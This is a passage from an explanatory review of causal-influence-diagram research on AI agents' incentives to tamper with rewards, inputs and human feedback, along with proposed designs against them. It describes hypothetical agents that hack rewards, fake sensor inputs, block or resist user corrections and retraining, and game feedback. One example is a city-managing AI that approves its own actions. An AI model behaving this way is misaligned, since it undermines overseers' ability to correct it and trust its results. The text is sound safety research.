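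The graph can't show how strong an incentive is either. When tampering succeeds once in a thousand tries, the incentive on the reward function is worth 0.0002, but the graph has the same path as when tampering always succeeds. *Agent Incentives* lists as a limitation that its results can't be used to compare one incentive with another. But if the path is missing, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. This is useful because designers rarely know the numbers, which may change as the agent becomes more capable.

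That guarantee holds only if the diagram has the right causal structure. Suppose tampering always succeeds, and an engineer draws an arrow straight from the decision to the reward but leaves out the one from the reward function to the reward. The diagram's predictions for each policy are still correct, because the decision completely determines the state of the reward function. The diagram even satisfies the weaker causal requirement that Heckerman and Shachter introduced in 1994. But it has no path from the reward function to the reward, so the test wrongly finds no incentive to control the reward function. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract example of the same failure, and for this reason they require the arrows to show the full causal structure of the environment. They add that designers often know this structure, since much of it follows from their own choices about the agent and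 its objective. However, causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams.

Even with a correct diagram, an agent may change a variable that the test says it has no incentive to control. Suppose that tampering with the reward also wipes a log file that has no influence on the reward. There is no instrumental control incentive on the log, but if tampering always succeeds, every optimal policy wipes it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a separate concept for such side effects, the impact incentive. Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies. Showing that there is no incentive to control an overseer's written ratings achieves little if the overseer's spoken comments still influence the reward, because an agent that flatters the overseer will change both.

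### Information, and an agent's own later actions

The same framework has two concepts for what an agent learns. A variable has value of information if the agent could get higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. For example, if an agent gets a reward of 1 for guessing a fair coin toss correctly and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is 1 when it can see the coin and 0.5 when it can't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision.

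A system can have a response incentive on a variable even when observing that variable would not help it. In one example in *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects later grades. Every optimal predictor therefore responds to race through the school, although adding race as an input would not improve its predictions. There is no response incentive on gender, because gender carries no information about grades here. A response incentive is a warning sign in fairness cases like this one, but designers want one on a shutdown button, because a system that responds to the button will stop when they press it.

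An agent can also have a reason to influence its later observations in order to get better information. The 2019 paper on incentives divided intervention incentives into those for direct control and those for information, and the reward-tampering work based a rule on this distinction. If every path from an observation to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative about something else.

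Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off. An agent takes a first action, reads a sensor, and then guesses the switch's position, receiving a reward of 1 if it is right. The sensor is correct 60% of the time, so the agent's expected reward is 0.6. If the agent uses its first action to clean the sensor, the accuracy rises to 90% and the expected reward to 0.9. If it instead rigs the sensor to read "on" every time, it has to guess blindly, and the expected reward falls to 0.5. This gains the agent nothing, because it can already guess "on" whenever it likes. Reversing the sensor's readings would make no difference, because the agent could reverse its guesses.

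This rule is useful for studying reward tampering because it separates two reasons an agent might influence a sensor. An agent that needs its camera only to decide what to do next has a reason to keep the lens clean. In the input-tampering model, the observation also has a direct arrow into the reward, so the agent can gain from what the image shows, whether or not it is accurate, and the rule does not rule out tampering. The rule also fails if the later action serves a different goal from the earlier one, because an agent that expects its successor to pursue something else may well want to mislead it.

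### Software, and more than one decision

Checking paths by eye becomes error-prone in larger diagrams. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source Python library that checks them automatically. The user lists the arrows and names the decision and utility nodes, and the library finds the variables that admit each of the four incentives: value of information, value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives. This step needs no probabilities. In the four-arrow diagram above, the test for instrumental control incentives picks out all four nodes, including the decision and the reward trivially. The result is the same for every row of the table. If the user supplies numbers, the library can also calculate optimal policies and the value of information. In the version described in the paper, the incentive tests accept only diagrams with a single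 decision, and calculating the size of an instrumental control incentive is listed as a feature to add.

The theorems apply only to diagrams with one decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision, which makes this restriction less severe. An analyst can also fix the policies for all later decisions and treat those decisions as ordinary nodes. But neither approach gives a complete test for diagrams with several separate decisions, such as the ones for reward tampering.

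Proving that an observation can be valuable is harder when the agent makes more than one decision, because a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose the agent sees a coin when making the first of two decisions, and gets a reward of 1 if its final choice matches the coin. If there were only one decision, this set-up would prove that seeing the coin is valuable. But the agent may be able to match the coin using the second decision alone, which makes the first observation worthless. A proof therefore needs a more elaborate model, in which the agent benefits from using the second decision to pass on what it observed at the first.

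van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, found such models and proved the first complete test for value of information with several decisions. Their test removes useless information links one at a time, since removing one can make another useless, and the order of removal doesn't affect the result. It applies to "soluble" diagrams, where it is always possible to work out the best rule for a decision without knowing which rules the agent followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions satisfies this condition, as do some agents that forget.

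The theorem leaves out one type of information, the agent's memory of its own past decisions. Suppose two decisions have to match, and the second can observe the first. The graphical test counts this observation as potentially useful, but the agent can choose both in advance and not need to observe the first. For diagrams that aren't soluble, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) extends the results to many more graphs but doesn't give a complete test. Both papers concern the value of information and don't extend the theorem on instrumental control incentives. Carey's 2024 thesis generalises that theorem from single variables to sets of variables, but only for one decision.

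Researchers can apply the control test to a sequence of actions by taking the actions one at a time. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method where each action earns credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, does this with the 2021 theorem. For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, paths run from each action to every later state and reward, so the diagram admits an incentive on all of them. Under the proposed method, the paths from an action reach only the next state and the reward and approval scores based on it. The paper's theorem is that the agent "has" a control incentive on these nearby nodes and none on later ones. The path test fully supports the claim about later nodes, which is the one that matters for safety, but it shows only that an incentive on the nearby nodes is possible.

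## Removing the path through the reward function and its inputs, 2019–2021

An agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function if no path leads from its actions through that function to the reward. Designers could try to cut the path near its start, by encrypting the function or running it on a machine the agent can't reach. Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most such defences. Their designs instead cut the path near its end, where the reward process feeds into the quantity the agent maximises. Designers choose that quantity, so they can change it without outwitting the agent.

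### Scoring the future with the present reward function

At step $k$ of an episode with $m$ steps, a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

This sum scores each future state with the settings that will be in force when that state arrives, so changing the settings can raise it. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces it with

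$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

which scores every future state with the settings in force now. In the diagram for the first move, the arrows $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ and $\Theta_3 \to R_3$ disappear, and $\Theta_1$ gains arrows into both rewards. The agent might score higher if $\Theta_1$ were different, but $\Theta_1$ has its value before the agent moves, so no path leads there from the move.

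In the earlier example with 20 states, an honest agent received a reward of 13, and an agent that first flipped the rock tile received 25 by filling the goal area with rocks. Under the original settings, the tampering plan is worth −5, so an agent that scores both plans with those settings prefers the honest one. A longer episode widens the gap.

Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. His Gödel machines are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) already contained a diagram of the design and allowed the agent to use either its current reward function or its initial one.

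The design requires an agent that can run the reward function on states it has only predicted, which Everitt and colleagues call query access. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent just receives a number for the state it is in. At each step, the agent in this design predicts the states that each policy would lead to, scores them with the current reward function, and takes the first action of the best policy. It repeats this at the next step with whatever reward function is then in force.

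### Plans that the agent later abandons

If the settings change between steps, the agent's goal changes too. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then several more removing them to make room for diamonds. Such behaviour is time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study time inconsistency in agents that value early rewards more than late ones in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Some common ways of discounting later rewards make an agent change its plan as time passes, sometimes with very poor results. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a rational policy still exists for an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent.

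A current-reward-function agent may or may not take such changes into account when it plans, and this determines how it treats its reward function. In the earlier case, the designers set both settings to $+1$ by mistake, and the user changes the rock setting to $-1$ from state 11 onwards. The agent gets one diamond and three rocks into the goal area by state 8. This time the rocks can be removed, and for simplicity a corrected agent removes all three in state 16. Under the initial settings, the full goal area is worth 4 per state. Measured by those settings, the agent gets $8 \times 4 + 5 \times 1 = 37$ if the correction goes ahead. If it prevents the correction, the rocks stay and it gets $13 \times 4 = 52$.

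A planner that foresees its own change of goal can therefore gain 15 by preventing the correction. Everitt and colleagues call such agents TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. A TI-considering agent plans backwards from the last step, working out what its later self would do under each possible reward function. Its diagram treats the agent at each step as a separate decision-maker with its own rewards. The incentive shows up as the path

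$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1,$$

where $R_3^1 = R(S_3;\Theta_1)$ is the third reward as the first agent scores it. The settings no longer affect that reward directly, but they affect what the agent does next. Claim 2 of the 2021 paper states that, under three assumptions about the reward function, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the function is to preserve it. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that AI systems would protect their objectives for this reason.

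Preserving the function, in this sense, means making sure that the later agent's actions are still optimal by the earlier agent's standards, even if the code changes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) illustrates this with a simulated agent that builds petrol or electric cars and can take an action that alters its reward function. The agent avoids the action whenever the new function would lead to different choices. But it has no reason to avoid a change that raises the reward for electric cars by too little to stop it building petrol cars. An agent may even have to edit its code to keep its present objective. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes an agent that weighs future periods differently as they get closer. It could rewrite its utility function so that its later self applies the weights its present self prefers.

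The other kind of planner, which Everitt and colleagues call TI-ignoring, chooses its first move as if it would keep pursuing its present goal for the rest of the episode. In the example, it expects 52 whether or not the user makes the correction, so it gains nothing by interfering. Its diagram also omits the information link $\Theta_2 \to A_2$, which removes the last path from the first move through the later settings to the reward. Claim 3 states that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, and the claim requires only two of the three assumptions. The link still exists in reality, since the later action will follow the later settings, but the diagram represents a hypothetical objective. Which learning algorithms optimise that objective is a separate question.

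In the 2021 gridworld, the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and stepping on the user's tile corrects it. A standard agent sets both settings to $+1$ and collects everything. A TI-considering agent goes around the user, leaves the setting tiles alone and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't try to avoid the user, so its reward function is corrected and it gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

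That good result depends partly on the layout. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep gathering rocks. It also does not protect a correct reward function. If the rock tile lies on the shortest route to the diamond, the agent walks over it and then starts collecting rocks, while a TI-considering agent takes a longer route around it. Everitt and colleagues therefore base the choice between the two agents on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

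A TI-ignoring agent also can't prepare for a correction it knows is coming. If rocks can't be removed from the goal area, a standard agent that expects the correction and can't interfere with it still collects only the diamond. A TI-ignoring agent collects all four objects because its current settings reward them. In a more drastic example from the 2019 version of the paper, an agent can launch a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The user will want no more diamonds after the first million, but a TI-ignoring agent launches the process anyway.

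For this reason the 2019 version calls such an agent only weakly corrigible, meaning it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent would also keep the channel for corrections working and avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

Each of the three assumptions in the 2021 paper rules out certain arrows in the diagram. If any of those arrows exists, the diagram again contains a path through the reward function.

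Assumption 1 is that the reward function is private, so the settings have no direct effect on the rest of the world. This assumption fails if other parties can read the settings. For example, a second robot in the gridworld might deliver a diamond to any agent with a rock setting of $-1$. An agent that values both rocks and diamonds could then flip its rock tile to get the delivery. A TI-ignoring agent would be especially prone to this, because it would plan to keep collecting rocks afterwards, overlooking that its later self will act on the new setting.

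Privacy is hard to defend when the reward function represents a person's preferences, since these affect what the person does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a cooking game. A human player starts out caring about the team's score and about delivering plates, but comes to like handling onions after doing it once. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences has a reason to stop the player from putting an onion in a pot, even if the onion would raise the score, because a player who likes handling onions would later make choices that rate worse by the initial preferences. Although the robot's reward function is fixed, the robot still has an incentive to control the player's preferences, because they influence what happens in the kitchen.

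Assumption 2 is that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop beyond what the state and action already provide:

$$P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t, A_t, \Theta_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t, A_t).$$

Without this assumption, a TI-considering agent may change its reward function to see how the user reacts. For instance, the user may know that a second diamond lies behind a wall, and respond to a flipped tile with a setting that reveals this. The agent could then flip the tile to learn about the diamond. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need the assumption, because it plans as if its later selves will never see the later settings.

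Assumption 3 is that the reward function is state-based, meaning it scores the layout of the grid at each step regardless of the settings in force. Designers could break this assumption by trying to prevent tampering, for example by subtracting 5 points for every step on which the settings differ from the originals. Later settings would then affect the agent's score directly, so even a TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to control them. The penalty would discourage the agent from flipping tiles, but it would apply equally when the user corrects a mistake, so the agent would gain by blocking the correction.

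Everitt and colleagues accept that many applications won't fully satisfy the assumptions. They expect designers to judge case by case how badly an assumption fails and what the consequences are.

### From planners to learning agents

Everitt and colleagues tested current-reward-function optimisation in the gridworld with pushable words, where a standard learner pushed the reward word and then collected rocks. Their agent learned separate value functions for rocks and diamonds in the goal area. At each step, it maximised the one that matched the words currently on the grid. It collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at the intended task. It didn't tamper with the reward word, although accidentally pushing the word could have made it start collecting rocks.

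The designers had helped this agent a lot by separating the reward rule from the rest of the grid and giving the agent one value function for each object the rule could mention. Everitt and colleagues think that most model-based algorithms, which plan with a model of the environment, would be fairly easy to convert. They expect model-free algorithms, which learn directly from the rewards, to be harder.

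*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapted the principle to agents that learn value estimates from stored experience. The method treats each new piece of experience as a possible change to what the agent values. It trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and another without it, then predicts how each would behave. It scores both predictions with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other.

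The rule limits the damage that any one piece of experience can do, as long as the estimates are accurate. Let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^0$ be the policies trained with and without the new experience, $J$ the true value of a policy and $\hat J$ the agent's estimate of it. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then accepting the experience means that

$$J(\pi^+) \ge \hat J(\pi^+) - \epsilon \ge \hat J(\pi^0) - \epsilon \ge J(\pi^0) - 2\epsilon.$$

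Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learners exploited such flaws in all seven environments, while the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, the new method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary learners.

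The method only works if the agent first learns from experience that contains no hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this experience in copies of the environments without the exploit. In a task where the agent moves a box, the method did no better than an ordinary learner when it skipped this preparation, but 300 preparatory training steps were enough for it to avoid the hack in every run. A simpler alternative kept the reward estimates from the preparation phase and never updated them. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks but failed badly where the estimates contained errors.

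Like TI-considering planning, the method considers what the agent would become, so it has the same drawback. Its acceptance rule would make the agent discard experience that conveys a user's correction if the agent's current estimates rate the corrected behaviour as worse.

### Rewarding the whole history

An agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate the future can still fake that function's inputs, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond over the camera lens. Everitt and colleagues explain in the 2019 version that designers can't hold the relation between the world and the camera image fixed, as they do with the reward settings, because that relation is too complicated to give the agent as a program.

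Even without any redesign, an agent that shares a camera with its reward function has a reason not to fake the image, because doing so would also deprive the agent of information it needs. With separate cameras, the agent can fool the reward function and still see where it is going.

The 2021 paper shows the problem in a gridworld where the agent sees only four cells, above and to the right of it. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four, and the fake stays in the same place in the agent's view as the agent moves. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

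One proposed solution is to base the reward on everything the agent has observed and done so far:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t, A_t; \Theta).$$

This keeps the arrow from the latest observation to the reward and adds arrows to the reward from all earlier observations and actions. The reward can then depend on how the latest image came about, including whether the agent visited the tile that makes fakes.

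Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids input tampering. A deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action for each history, so the reward function can give reward only if the agent has followed the policy at every step. In the gridworld, such a function rewards an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. Faking a diamond requires a different move, after which the agent gets no more reward.

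Designers who could write this function would already know the policy, and programming the agent with that policy directly would usually be easier. A useful reward function identifies when the task is finished without specifying how to do it. Claim 7 doesn't include a method for building such a function, which is hard when the agent can influence the link between the task and the images. Even the existence result is conditional, because in an unpredictable environment a policy can usually do the task reliably only if the observations contain some information about the task's progress.

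History-based rewards don't in general prevent an agent from tampering with the reward function. Even a function that takes every past misstep into account can't penalise the agent once the agent has replaced it. Designers can, however, combine history-based rewards with current-reward-function optimisation.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Most planning agents already condense their history into a belief state, which they use to predict what comes next. The belief state may be a list of probabilities for possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. Building on Hibbard's proposal, Everitt and colleagues consider a reward $R(B_t;\Theta)$ that depends on the belief state $B_t$ instead of the raw observation.

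This replaces the direct arrow from the observation to the reward with the path $O_t \to B_t \to R_t$. A path still runs from the agent's actions through the camera to the reward, so the graph alone doesn't rule out input tampering. But the belief state also depends on the agent's actions. An agent that knows it has just put a fake diamond in its view can still believe that the goal area is empty, and a reward based on that belief gives it nothing for the fake.

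For this to work, the agent's beliefs have to track the real diamond. This is possible in the gridworld because adding a fifth fake clears all the fakes and restores the true view, so a model trained to predict future images has to remember where the real diamond is. If nothing the agent could ever observe would reveal whether the task was done, predicting images would not require the belief state to contain that information. The belief state also can't contain more information than the history it summarises.

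The method of Opryshko and colleagues had this requirement in a gridworld about watering tomatoes. A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato without watering any. The method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. The experiment supports the idea that an accurate model of the world removes the advantage of faking inputs, but the agent didn't have to learn that model.

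The reward function also has to turn beliefs into reward without giving the agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the diamond is in the goal area and can uncover its camera to check. If the reward equals the agent's probability, the agent expects 0.6 whether it looks or not. If the reward is 1 whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, the agent gets 1 for certain by keeping the camera covered and expects only 0.6 if it looks. If the threshold is 0.9, the agent gets nothing without looking and expects 0.6 if it looks. Everitt and colleagues recommend the cautious version, which gives reward only when the agent's beliefs make it clear that the task is done.

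Belief-based rewards also create a new target for tampering, the predictive model that produces the belief states. In the paper's example, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another represents the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the agent switched from the first model to the second, a reward function designed for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the environment had changed.

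The agent's objective can therefore change whenever its predictive model changes, and the two kinds of planner differ as before. Claim 8 states that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model when the reward function is fixed. The agent could then resist further training that would make its predictions more accurate. It could also keep its objective by adjusting the reward function to match the new model. Claim 9 states that a TI-ignoring agent with a fixed reward function has no instrumental goal to influence its future predictive models. Both claims assume that the predictive model is private.

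Under Claim 9, the meaning of the belief states stays stable, so a reward function could in principle learn to interpret them. The claim doesn't guarantee that the function will interpret them correctly. If the function misinterprets them, the agent may find belief states that wrongly earn a high reward, much as it might exploit any other flaw in a reward function.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues also ask whether an agent would tamper with its own memory to believe that things are going well. They conclude that the agents they cover would not, because these agents choose actions by their present beliefs about future states. An agent that can predict that the goal area will be empty gains nothing by making its future self believe otherwise. This conclusion depends on treating the planner and its world model as a single agent. In practice, a planner trained against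 a learned model sometimes finds policies that exploit the model's errors and fail in the real environment. Everitt and colleagues regard this as the less dangerous problem, because it usually makes the agent ineffective rather than effective at the wrong goal.

### Two devices and their costs

Every design in the 2021 paper except history-based rewards uses one or both of two methods. The first is to evaluate the future with the current version of a variable, so that the agent can't gain by changing it. Current-reward-function optimisation does this with the reward function, and belief-based rewards do it with the predictive model. The second is to base the reward on a latent variable, which the agent can't observe directly or influence. Designs that learn the intended reward function from a person's feedback use this method, either by treating the person's intention as the latent variable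 or by using what the person would have said if the agent had behaved differently.

Using the current version of a variable makes the agent time-inconsistent, so designers have to choose between an agent that protects its present objective and one that can't anticipate corrections. Latent variables avoid this choice, but they are harder to specify and take more computation to optimise. The two approaches can be combined, and the paper includes a diagram of an agent that ignores its time-inconsistency (TI-ignoring) and has belief-based rewards. Under reasonable assumptions, according to the paper, tampering is not an instrumental goal for this agent.

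Relying on an early version of a person's preferences also creates a problem that Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. In one example, a recommender system learns a man's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, and then optimises for them permanently. If he later lost interest in conspiracy theories, the system would try to revive it. A current-reward-function agent would adopt a new reward function if someone supplied one, but this may not help, because the man may ask for more of the same each time the designers consult him.

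The test for an instrumental control incentive also fails to detect some side effects. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to write, and he ends up miserable. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, so the test does not detect it, just as it did not detect the wiped log file. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work, along with the instrumental goals of agents with built-in objectives.

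None of the designs corrects a reward function that was wrong from the start, such as the one the boat-racing agent exploited. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their method. If the agent has already learned to value the boosts on the race course, the method will accept experience that teaches the agent to circle them forever.

The analysis also assumes that the agent learns online and that people can update its reward function. Both conditions allow the TI-ignoring agent in the gridworld to end up collecting diamonds despite starting with the wrong settings. Changing the reward function after release would not correct a system trained offline and then frozen.

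## Learned reward functions and the incentive to tamper with feedback, 2019–2021

Designers can routinely correct a faulty reward function by learning it from people's feedback while the agent works. When the agent finds a way to score well without doing the task, someone rates that behaviour poorly and the reward function changes. But this also gives the agent an opportunity to manipulate the feedback in its own favour, which is called feedback tampering. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed designs in which an agent learns its reward function but gains nothing by influencing what it learns.

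### The feedback loop

Online reward modelling repeats three steps. The agent acts, a person gives feedback $D_t$ on what happened, and a program called the reward model refits the reward function to all the feedback so far. The new function then scores what the agent does next. If people compare pairs of recordings of the agent's behaviour, for instance, the reward model picks a function that agrees with as many of their choices as possible. Everitt and colleagues call such a model naive because it treats all feedback as accurate.

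*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws the loop by adding two things to the ordinary diagram of states, actions and rewards: a node for each piece of feedback and a node $\Theta_*$ for what the person wants, which the agent can't see. The new relations are

$$D_t = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_t, A_t; \Theta_*), \qquad R_t = M(S_t \mid D_1, \dots, D_{t-1}),$$

where $G$ is whatever process produces the feedback and $M$ is the reward model. The first action can now affect the third reward through $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, as the designers want, or through $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_3$. The reward model has no node of its own, to keep the diagram simple. With a node $\Theta_3$ for the settings fitted to the first two pieces of feedback, the second path becomes

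$$A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3.$$

This is the path through the reward function again, with a person's feedback in the middle. The node $\Theta_*$ can't be left out in the same way, because it explains why two pieces of feedback from one person tend to agree even though neither causes the other.

Everitt and colleagues give a numerical example. An agent can look for rocks or diamonds, or ask for feedback from an expert, who tells the truth, or from a "fool", who always says "rocks". Looking for a rock always succeeds, and looking for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it finds what the latest feedback named. The expert has already said "diamonds", and the agent has two actions left. If it looks for diamonds twice, its expected reward is 0.5. If it asks the fool and then picks up a rock, it gets a reward of 1, although the person wanted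 diamonds.

In a more elaborate story from the same paper, a city lets an AI manage its water, traffic and public funding. The AI learns from preferences that residents submit through a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences too, and soon approves all of its own actions.

*REALab* (2020) describes a platform for studying tampering and treats the problem as general, because an agent's actions can influence any feedback mechanism. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) extends the concern to systems that could persuade people to give approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes separating the collection of feedback from the effects of the action.

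Current-reward-function optimisation gives mixed results here. Everitt and colleagues imagine a gridworld where the expert and the fool chase the agent to deliver their feedback. A TI-considering agent protects its current settings, so it runs from both until one catches it, and then only from the other. A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor seeks anyone, so it gets the right reward function only if it happens to meet the expert first. The designers would prefer an agent that seeks good feedback and has no reason to seek bad feedback.

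### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define what it means for an agent to steer its own learning. They describe a learning process as a rule that maps an episode's complete history $h$ to a probability $P(R \mid h)$ for each possible reward function $R$. In their running example, a child can ask only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

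Suppose the child believes that the parents agree, but doesn't know which career they favour. It makes no difference whom the child asks, since either parent will reveal the same fact. This process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the environments the agent might be in. The environment fixes the reward function, and the history only gives evidence about the environment.

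Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then pick a reward function by picking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible functions. They compare riggability to an incentive for feedback tampering.

A process can also be unriggable but still influenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either, so the choice of parent doesn't change the expected reward function. But when the tosses would make the mother say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learned function depends on whom the child asks, and not on the environment alone.

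Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence about a fixed fact to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. (Everitt and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning by this weaker property, that the agent's actions leave the expected result unchanged, but their designs meet the stronger definition too.)

Unriggable processes still allow some manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it gets 1 if its own side loses. With or without the swap, the agent has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will choose the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

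Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. The reward functions in this construction can be odd. In the example of the parents who answer independently, let $R_B$ and $R_D$ be the banker and doctor reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the constructed function is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, and if they would disagree, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know which case holds, so the expected reward function is the average of the two, which is $R_B$.

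The constructed process has the same optimal behaviour as the original, so an uninfluenceable version of the chess agent would still lose on purpose. Uninfluenceable learning stops the agent from steering what it learns, but the designers must also make the reward function depend on the right facts.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose actions that lower its reward under every reward function it might learn. In a version of the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

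| Child asks | Value by the banker function | Value by the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function. The child asks the mother anyway, because that earns 9 under the banker function, while asking the father earns only 1 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced with others, without changing how histories lead to conclusions, so that the new agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative under every reward function it could have learned.

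### Learning the intended reward function directly

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and an agent act in the same environment for the same reward. Only the person knows what earns reward, so the agent must infer it from the person's actions. If those actions are read as feedback, CIRL looks much like reward modelling, but the two have different diagrams in the frameworks paper. In reward modelling, the person's wishes affect the reward only through the feedback, $\Theta_* \to D_2 \to R_3$. In CIRL, $\Theta_*$ has a direct arrow to every reward, and the person's actions have none. The agent sees the person's actions but not the rewards, so it may finish an episode without knowing how well it did.

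Everitt and colleagues call the general design direct learning. The intended settings $\Theta_*$ have arrows into all the rewards and all the user's data, and nothing has an arrow into $\Theta_*$. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible $\Theta_*$. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule, using a likelihood function that gives the probability of each piece of data for each possible $\Theta_*$ and each situation. If the agent averages over everything it might observe under a policy $\pi$, its beliefs stay where they began:

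$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid S_{1:m}, D_{1:m}) \mid \pi\big] = P(\Theta_* = \theta).$$

To compare this with naive reward modelling, take the expert and the fool again, but suppose nobody has given any feedback yet. The person is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Ten steps remain, and asking for feedback uses one of them. The naive model gives no reward until it has some feedback. The expected rewards are:

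| Plan | Naive reward modelling | Direct learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collect rocks without asking | 0 | 5 |
| Ask the expert and collect what the expert names | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| Ask the fool and collect rocks | 9 | 4.5 |

The naive agent asks the fool, but the direct learner asks the expert. The direct learner takes into account that the fool says "rocks" whatever the person wants, so asking the fool would provide no information and waste a step.

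Claim 4 of the 2021 paper generalises this. A direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. The claim needs versions of the three assumptions behind current-reward-function optimisation. The data must have no direct effect on the rest of the world, the intended settings must have no direct effect on how the world develops, and the rewards must not depend on the data. Every path from the data to a reward then passes through the agent's later actions, so by the earlier rule the only reason the agent could have to influence the data is to gain information.

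CIRL itself doesn't satisfy the first assumption, because the person's actions change the next state. When a person carries a diamond to the goal area, the agent learns something about the person's wishes, but the action also puts a diamond in the goal area. The agent can therefore have a reason to influence the person's actions to get diamonds moved, as well as to get information.

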